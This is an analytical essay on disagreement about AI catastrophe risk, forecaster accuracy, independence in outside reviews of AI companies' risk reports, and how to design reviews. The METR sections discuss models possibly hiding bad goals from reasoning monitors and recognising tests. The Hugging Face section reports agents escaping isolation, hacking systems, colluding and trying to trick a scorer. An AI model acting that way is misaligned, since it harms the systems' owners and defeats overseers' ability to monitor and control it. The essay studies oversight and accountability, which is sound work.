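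Moral differences seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree*, a paper on debates about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. In the institute's project, most of the dispute was causal, about whether advanced AI would develop dangerous goals and whether people would stop it in time. Several sceptics said even their low estimates were too high for comfort. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of people dying in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

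Group loyalty is harder to rule out. Each side would learn most from a change of mind among its own people. Loyalty could explain this, but so could trust in those people's judgement and an assumption that only strong new evidence would move them. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but admit that they can't separate the two. The concerned group would also learn a little from superforecasters changing their minds, which counts slightly against simple loyalty.

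### What each side should now believe

Philosophers have studied how to respond when an equally capable person disagrees. They call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same relevant evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other $45. On the conciliatory view, if the friends have been right equally often in the past, both should become much less confident, including the one who did the sum correctly.

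The steadfast view allows a person to keep their opinion in at least some disputes between peers. Thomas Kelly argued that if one person has reasoned well from the evidence and the other badly, it is odd to require both to change their views equally, since the evidence still supports the first person's conclusion. But both people will think they are the one who reasoned well. Christensen therefore holds that a person's reason for discounting an opponent must be independent of the disputed reasoning. A sceptic can't dismiss the concerned group merely for trusting theoretical arguments, because whether to trust them is part of the dispute, but could do so by citing a record of how often similar arguments had failed.

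Adam Elga, another defender of conciliation, adds a qualification that fits the institute's project well. When two people disagree about a whole network of related questions, each may doubt that the other is a peer. Blake thinks Yael is wrong about base rates, theoretical arguments and how societies react to danger, and so may not expect Yael to be right about extinction. But Yael can discount Blake's view for the same reason, and if both do this, neither learns anything from an intelligent opponent.

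Conciliation also requires very different adjustments from each side. A person might conciliate by averaging the two groups' final medians, weighting their opponents' median by the chance they give their opponents of having the right approach.

| Weight given to the other side | Sceptic's new estimate | Concerned person's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.32% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 18% |
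| 50% | 10% | 10% |

A sceptic who gives the concerned group a 10% chance of being right should multiply their own estimate by about 17, while a concerned person who gives the sceptics the same chance should barely change theirs. A sceptic who stays at 0.12% after taking the other side seriously is giving it less than a 1% chance of being right. Few sceptics seem to have been that confident, since many described their forecasts as rough guesses.

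This rule should give weight only to forecasters who know the subject or have a good record on related questions. Otherwise, anyone could announce a 20% chance that some new technology will end the world, and a 10% weight would commit everyone else to at least 2%. The method of averaging also matters. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which the institute used for the METR question, gives 1.7%. A sceptic may also have already allowed for disagreement or error. One said that their answers to Carlsmith's six questions multiplied to about a hundredth of their official forecast, which they had kept higher partly because the date was so distant.

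Two participants did move their forecasts toward other people's. One raised an estimate partly because someone else's was higher than expected, and another doubled a very low forecast because most people's were above it. The second cited "wisdom of the crowds", which is a sensible reason if the crowd's opinions are reasonably independent. The concerned group's opinions probably weren't, since many of its members came from one intellectual community and had read the same arguments.

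For these reasons, a sceptic at 0.12% should probably move to 1% or more, and a concerned participant at 20% should come down, though not by a large factor unless they treat the sceptics as full peers. On Kelly's view, either can resist moving only by showing exactly where the other side's reasoning fails. Neither group did that to the other's satisfaction in eight weeks.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

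Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, which allows a partial check on whose forecasts deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, published in 2025, scores 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports pooling opinions, at least on questions that resolve within a few years.

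Both groups badly underestimated AI. The figures below are the average probabilities they gave to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
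| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four results largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but a fair ratio is probably much closer to those in the last column. It is still reasonable to trust these experts more than superforecasters about how fast AI will improve.

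Other results favour the sceptics' way of thinking. Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. Experts also expected too much progress in climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may simply tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

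The accuracy scores have not shown whose view of the distant future is better. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. With only 38 questions, luck affects the scores, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Still, the results don't support the claim that the most accurate forecasters are either the most or the least worried.

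The errors about AI matter to the long-run dispute in a less direct way. If we ignore catastrophes from weaker systems, a sceptic's estimate is

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe if there is powerful AI).

The sceptics in the 2023 project already put the first factor at 90%. Even if rapid progress raised it to 100%, an estimate of 0.12% would rise only to 0.13%. Faster progress would change their conclusion much only if it increased the second factor. It could, because several of their reasons for optimism depended on time. They expected long delays before AI controlled anything important, and James, one of the sceptics, said his view would be substantially different for later centuries. If AI arrives decades before they expected, these reasons become weaker. An early arrival would have less effect on their argument that killing everybody is hard and their doubt that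 AI systems would want to.

The concerned group also can't treat a high benchmark score as support for all its beliefs. A model that solves Olympiad problems shows that its developers can build powerful systems sooner than most forecasters thought, but this result is almost as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute has since set up a standing panel to collect further forecasts. One of the 2030 questions is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have been right, but the result will favour them by only 99 to 91.

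## Access and independence in reviews of AI companies' risk reports

Philosophers and forecasters can judge the general case for AI catastrophe from public writing. A company's claim that its own AI system is safe is harder to check, because it depends partly on information that only the company holds, such as how it trained the system and what its monitoring has caught. Reviewers have to ask the company for this information, and the company can set conditions on sharing it.

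### The parts of independence

A reviewer who works for a different organisation may still depend on the company in several ways. To judge how independent a review is, a reader needs to know:

- who chooses the reviewer, since a company can pick someone it expects to be sympathetic
- who pays, since a reviewer who needs the fee has a reason to please whoever provides it
- who controls access, including the questions and dates the reviewer may look into
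- who may cut text from the review
- who decides whether to publish it

Reviewers who are given access to a company's private evidence can check it, but they usually lose some independence, since they may hold back criticism in order to be invited again. Reviewers without access don't depend on the company, but they have to judge the report without seeing that evidence. Suppose a report has a flaw that an outsider would find 10% of the time and an invited reviewer 70% of the time. If the invited reviewer kept quiet about half of such flaws, the public would still learn of the flaw 35% of the time. Some loss of independence can therefore be worth accepting, but readers seldom know how often a reviewer keeps quiet.

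### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the danger that the company's AI systems would sabotage people's work. Its authors included Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 for passing up chances to test itself. The report concluded that the models in use that summer posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on bad goals of their own and contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. This claim is much narrower than Carlsmith's. It covers neither human misuse nor the far more capable systems that most arguments for catastrophe are about.

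Anthropic asked METR to review the report. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR's staff saw, including the full unredacted text, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests, and answers to a checklist of facts that METR wanted to rely on.

The checklist led to the clearest benefit of access. Models like Claude Opus 4 write out their reasoning before answering, and people monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. METR asked whether training might have taught the model to keep such signs out of it. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do so. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could not have found this mistake by reading the published version.

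METR also tried to check whether the answers were honest. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used to train the newer model. The review therefore relied heavily on Anthropic's good faith.

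METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of its reasons. The model might have learned to conceal bad goals without writing anything about them, and it might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor problems, some of them new. METR found Anthropic's redactions justified, and Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information without changing anything.

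In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. They again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, they were uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. They said they were more confident overall because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence available to anyone.

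After Anthropic revised this report, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. It published a review of each version and recommended the review of the original to readers (METR, 2026). That was good practice, because the later review alone would have made Anthropic's original reasoning look better than it was.

METR withdrew or softened some other criticisms because of private explanations from Anthropic, which readers can't assess. In one such exchange, Anthropic said that an experiment on covert sabotage had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

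### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

METR's harshest review, from May 2026, was about whether the same model might cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic considered this very unlikely, mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the tools around it.

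METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance would have counted as a no. Five employees had at first given more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Supporters of a research programme make the same error when they look for mistakes only in unwelcome reviews. Anthropic said in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly given a new answer. METR (2026) criticised the company for counting that person as a no and expected it to correct this in the public report.

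METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. METR based that judgment on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic can fairly cite METR as agreeing with its conclusion, but not as endorsing its argument.

### What a veto does to the evidence

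Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing either of the 2026 reviews. It let both appear, and required only that METR reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR says that in future it wants companies to be able to remove only sensitive information.

Published praise can still be informative when the company can veto a review's publication. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones, and the company blocks every unfavourable review. A published endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it should raise a reader's belief that the report is sound from 50% to 75%, just as it would without the veto. The veto mainly keeps readers from learning about unfavourable reviews. If the company sends half of its reports for review, regardless of quality, and nobody knows which half, a reader who sees no review should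 lower that belief only from 50% to 39%. A reader who knows that a review took place but was not published should lower it to about 13%.

Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have noticed if no review appeared. This safeguard doesn't work if the reviewer softens its criticism because it fears a veto. If that fear led the reviewer to endorse 50% of unsound reports, an endorsement would raise the probability that a report is sound to only 64%.

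### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate, and they carried out a single joint investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that the attackers coordinated there. The attackers' main motive seemed to be to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR. Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist but was also under contract to METR, according to a disclosure in METR's copy of the report, so METR and Redwood don't count as two independent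 opinions.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and agreed seven questions with them. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test its agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This was a fair question, and the investigators found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible and led agents to look for ways to cheat. But they agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, so their findings can't support a claim that OpenAI has made a repeat unlikely.

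The investigators received only part of the access that METR considers necessary. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, most of which lacked a small part of the agent's activity. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they described gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied much more data.

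The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed it because there was too much material for people to read, and GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Copies of this model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators admit that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators also changed some of their emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They say the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They declined a fee, but they add in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging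 companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged that OpenAI's models had broken out of isolation and compromised both companies' systems. But Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the full report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's full report before publication and did not check its claims.

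Hugging Face could more easily publish without permission because it had evidence on its own computers. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were responsible, and later published an analysis that included lines of code. It could show what the agents had done to its systems, but not how they had reasoned inside OpenAI's systems.

### Embedded evaluators

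In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had earlier advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord committing them to work with external auditors or evaluators.

METR had already gained some freedom to publish its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks across the industry, because the participating companies had no right to approve publication. METR still warned that it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

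Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives more detail on the terms.

| | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Hugging Face investigation | METR inside Anthropic |
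|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who pays | METR's standard policy is to take no payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of models | Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funds |
| Access | Documents and answers from Anthropic | Six days at OpenAI, with data that OpenAI supplied | Company laptops, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
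| Who may cut text | Anthropic, to protect sensitive information | OpenAI, for any non-public information | Anthropic, in narrow categories such as customer data and model design |
| Who decides on publication | Anthropic could veto the 2026 reviews | METR and Redwood could describe the terms, but OpenAI could redact other non-public details | METR |

The new arrangement gives METR much more control over access, cuts and publication. METR may also describe cuts in general terms and say whether it thinks they are justified. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluator, and not all its evaluators have this much control. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its narrower reviews. Evaluators at a middle level see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval.

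Payment also varies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard because of the joint group, and a harsh assessment could cost it more than the review fee.

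OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If METR becomes a main source of assurance about both companies, any blind spot it has will affect what the public learns about each.

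Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk, and will learn less from interviews if employees fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed this.

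### A legal duty to be audited

A voluntary review may never take place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so, and thinks it should next time.

Illinois's SB 315 would require AI companies to be audited instead of leaving the choice to them. Anthropic backed the bill, but The Decoder reports that Amodei now wants governments to go further by requiring testing by qualified third parties and giving an agency the power to block dangerous models. An audit duty ensures that a review takes place, but it changes the other parts of independence only if the law also settles who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who controls the published text. If the company keeps all of those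 powers, it can meet the duty by hiring an auditor who may be lenient in order to be rehired.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have an environmental audit every year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

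Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. A pass therefore raised the chance that a factory was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%, a likelihood ratio of at most 1.13.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a standard. If the same reduction applied to the smoke readings, and every clean factory passed, a pass would raise the chance that a factory was within the limit from 41% to about 80%. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the terms of their work mattered more than their character.

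The experiment by Duflo and her colleagues is good evidence against relying on auditors whom a company both selects and pays, even when the law requires an audit. It doesn't show that payment alone corrupts reviewers, because they changed selection, payment and checking together. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions but nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Someone could still repeat part of an evaluator's work, such as the interviews or the reading of transcripts, if the company gave them the same access.

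Accenture's position is closest to that of the old auditors in Gujarat, since Anthropic chose it and pays it. METR takes no fee but still depends on companies for access. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows that a reviewer can publish unwelcome findings even when the company has a veto. But the old auditors also reported some violations, and only a second set of measurements showed how many they had left out.

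## How to design a review that could count against the programme

In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more truthfully when the terms of their work improved. People who organise a review of an AI risk argument can also set its terms, by deciding what each verdict would mean, who will give it and what will happen afterwards. They have to do this before the reviewers start, while neither side knows which verdict it will have to accept.

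### Registered reports

The best evidence for deciding in advance comes from registered reports, a kind of scientific article that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. Researchers send a journal their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, over 300 journals now offer the format.

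*An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, using the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. *Editorial Perspective*, which recommends registered reports for mental health research, cites another count in which 60% of 127 had null results.

Suppose that half of the hypotheses in each group were true. For 96% of ordinary papers to report support, at least 92% of the false hypotheses must have received it. A favourable result in an ordinary paper would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.09 and would raise a reader's belief in the hypothesis from 50% to no more than 52%. In registered reports, if 5% of the false hypotheses received support by chance, 83% of the true ones must have received it. A favourable result would then have a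 likelihood ratio of about 17 and would raise the reader's belief from 50% to 94%.

Researchers might choose the format for their riskier ideas, which could explain part of the difference. Randomised experiments could settle this, but only 5 of the 105 studies in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review of measures like this one, had that design. Poor quality is a less likely explanation for the null results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated papers on 19 criteria, and the ordinary papers did not score higher on any.

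Parapsychology is a closer parallel to AI risk, because people dispute the field's core assumption. *Registered reports* analysed 60 parapsychology papers and found that 28.4% of the statistical tests in unregistered papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in registered ones. If telepathy doesn't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The rate in registered papers is consistent with that, since its margin of error runs from 4.0% to 16.8%. A reader who saw only the unregistered papers would have thought the evidence for the programme was much stronger.

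### The procedure

A review of an argument collects no data, but its organisers can treat the verdict as a journal treats the results of a registered report. They should take the following steps in order.

1. Name one core assumption, in words that supporters and critics both accept. Otherwise supporters can answer any objection by saying that the programme never depended on the claim in question, and critics can present a flaw in a side issue as a refutation.
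2. List the possible verdicts, and ask supporters and critics how probable each one is if the assumption is true and if it is false. This stops both sides from deciding what a verdict means after they have seen it. Soares gave only one overall probability for each verdict on MIRI's papers, which left its meaning open to dispute.
3. Commit to a change. Each side says how far each verdict would move its belief, and a funder says what it would do with its money. Without this step, people can accept an unwelcome verdict politely and carry on as before.
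4. Choose the reviewers by a rule that both sides accept. For example, each side could propose twenty qualified people and strike five from the other's list, and the organisers could then draw names by lot. This prevents supporters from picking friends and critics from picking enemies. The organisers should also report how many people declined, and pay the reviewers from a fund that neither side controls.
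5. Have the reviewers restate the argument until its authors agree with the restatement, so that the authors can't later dismiss an objection as a misunderstanding.
6. Give the reviewers control pieces as well, meaning other arguments that the organisers know to be sound or flawed, without saying which are which. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewers would have praised or rejected anything.
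7. Ask a third party to assign each review to one of the listed verdicts. This prevents each side from claiming a mixed review as a victory.
8. Publish every review, including those of the control pieces, so that nobody can show only the favourable ones. A journal or conference could agree to publish before the review begins. *Position* (2025) proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine-learning conferences, which would be a natural place for unwelcome verdicts.

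### Checking that reviewers understand the argument

*Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading* (Muehlhauser, 2016) discusses a rule that the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends to critics: restate your opponent's view so well that they wish they had put it that way. Muehlhauser observes that critics almost never do this, and that it may not be worth the effort. In a formal review it usually is, because the easiest way for a programme to dismiss a bad verdict is to say that the reviewers misunderstood its arguments, and this is also the excuse that outsiders find hardest to check.

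The authors also need a limit, since they could otherwise refuse forever to agree that anyone had understood them. After two attempts, the organisers could switch to Caplan's ideological Turing test. They would mix the reviewers' restatements with some by supporters, and ask other supporters which ones they accept. Econlib describes an early version from 1972, in which students for and against the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Students in each camp rejected more of the statements for their own side when opponents had written them.

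In a study of 1,648 people, described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, members of each American party could pass as members of the other. So passing such a test may show only that someone knows what the other side typically says, which isn't enough to judge a technical argument. In a harder test, the reviewers would predict how the authors will answer a new objection, while the authors write their answer separately.

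Either check is better than asking reviewers whether they have understood. To measure open-mindedness without relying on self-reports, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025, *The ideological turing test*) recruited 1,200 people from opposite sides of three British controversies and measured how accurately they represented their opponents' arguments.

### What control pieces reveal

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, tested reviewers with work that should have passed. They took 12 articles that well-regarded American journals had published 18 to 32 months earlier, invented new authors and institutions for them, and sent each back to the journal that had published it. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, and 16 of the 18 reviewers advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

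If all nine articles were sound, these referees rejected sound work 89% of the time. Even if they rejected every flawed article, a rejection would lower a reader's belief that an article was sound only from 50% to 47% (a likelihood ratio of 0.89). The journals could have been wrong to accept the articles the first time, so organisers should use sound control pieces that both sides have checked, rather than rely on acceptance by a journal.

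Flawed control pieces test for the opposite weakness, missing real errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and short training courses helped only slightly. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding a particular fatal error, and never reports one that isn't there, a clean verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.71, or 1.4, in favour of the error being absent. Four clean verdicts would have a ratio of 3.9 if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. But the reviewers found some errors much more often than others, so all four could easily miss the same one.

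To make a flawed piece about AI risk, the organisers could take an argument that both sides accept and damage one step, for example by multiplying the probabilities of three events as if they had no common cause, or by using "goal" in two senses. Some pieces should have a step missing, because reviewers find omissions especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. Carlsmith's report had a gap of this kind, with little discussion of whether a misaligned system would think seizing power was worth the risk.

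The pieces can be short. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives AI models pairs of short experiment designs, one of which contains a damaging change, and asks them to pick the sounder one. People can check such pairs with less effort than whole papers. The same format would suit arguments, with two versions of a single page.

Control pieces work less well if the reviewers can tell which argument is the real subject of the review. Few of Peters and Ceci's referees recognised the articles, but many AI researchers would recognise Carlsmith's six premises. The organisers can rewrite all the pieces in the same style and choose controls on similar subjects, though some reviewers will probably still guess.

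### Agreeing on what a reviewer said

A dispute in 2022 shows why a third party should classify the verdicts. Open Philanthropy had published outside reviews of two of its reports, one on when advanced AI might arrive and one on whether it could cause explosive economic growth. In the comments on Beckstead's announcement of the Future Fund's prize, a reader quoted three reviews of the first report and classified all of them as strongly negative. He classified two of the three economists' reviews of the second report the same way. The reports' author replied that the reviews were more positive than that. Ben Jones, one of the economists, thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely but also called the second report "admirably clear".

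They agreed about what Jones had written but disagreed about whether it was a negative review. They would have had little to argue about if the organisers had asked separate questions about the conclusion and the writing, and had said beforehand which answer mattered.

Classification can take little human effort when the question is narrow. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models from three companies to decide whether a review had identified a planted error. The three agreed in the first round on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. However, models can agree and be wrong, and the study compared their decisions with a human's on only one paper. It is also harder to judge whether a philosopher's objection undermines a core assumption, so a person acceptable to both sides should make that decision.

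### A worked example

Suppose a funder supports research on how to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. The core assumption is that highly capable systems trained by current methods will usually resist shutdown unless developers take special measures. The funder gives this an 85% chance of being true, and a critic gives it 20%.

The funder and the critic agree on eight reviewers and four possible verdicts on the argument for the assumption. A "serious gap" is one that leaves the assumption without support and that the authors can't fill within a month. At least five reviewers must choose the same verdict; otherwise the panel is split. The funder and the critic then write down these invented probabilities, which also allow for the assumption being true even if the argument for it is bad.

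| Panel's verdict | Funder: if true | Funder: if false | Critic: if true | Critic: if false | Funder's belief, from 85% | Critic's belief, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious gap | 45% | 15% | 30% | 5% | 94% | 60% |
| Serious gap | 10% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 59% | 9% |
| Too speculative to judge | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% | 85% | 20% |
| Split | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 85% | 27% |

The funder promises to spend a third of next year's budget on testing the assumption directly if its confidence in the assumption falls below 60%. The critic promises to say publicly if her own confidence in it rises above 50%.

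If the panel finds a serious gap, the funder's belief in the assumption falls to 59% and it has to move the money. A belief still above 50% is reasonable given where the funder started. If the panel finds no serious gap, the critic has to revise her belief further than the funder would have. She had said that reviewers would almost never miss a gap if the assumption were false, so on her own figures, finding none is strong evidence that it is true.

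Now suppose six reviewers call the assumption too speculative to judge. Both sides had said this verdict was equally likely whether the assumption was true or false, so neither should change its mind. The funder can't present the result as eight experts failing to refute the argument, and the critic can't present it as experts refusing to take the argument seriously.

Readers can also compare the two forecasts. The funder's figures imply a 40.5% chance that the panel will find no serious gap, and the critic's imply 10%. If the panel finds none, the funder will have given the correct result about four times the probability the critic did. It will have predicted the reviewers better, although this doesn't show that it understands AI better.

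Both sides assume in all these figures that the panel passes a test with eight control pieces, four sound and four flawed. To pass, it must find a serious gap in at least three of the flawed pieces and in no more than one of the sound ones. A panel that finds gaps in 90% of everything it reads has less than a 1% chance of passing, and one that guesses has about a 10% chance. But a fairly good panel, which finds gaps in 75% of flawed pieces and 20% of sound ones, would pass only 60% of the time. More control pieces would make the test fairer but take more of the reviewers' time.

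### The Future Fund's prize

Two funders have offered money to people who could change their minds about AI. The Future Fund's 2022 prize came closer to the procedure, because Beckstead, who had moved there from Open Philanthropy, published his probabilities and the changes to them that would earn a payment. The table adds the likelihood ratio each change would have required. A ratio of 5 "against", for example, means the evidence must be five times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, and "for" means the reverse.

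| Claim | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | Ratio needed | $1.5 million for moving it | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | 2.3 against or 3.1 for | below 3% or above 75% | 5.7 against or 17 for |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 2.3 against or 3.3 for | below 3% or above 75% | 8.1 against or 12 for |
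| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 against | no prize | |

The lower thresholds didn't require overwhelming evidence. The fatal objection in the report's first worked example, with a ratio of 0.29, would have been enough to win $500,000. Yet Beckstead wrote that the existing reviews of Carlsmith's report, though helpful to varying degrees, would not have won large prizes. So he didn't think any of those reviews, on its own, justified a change of this size.

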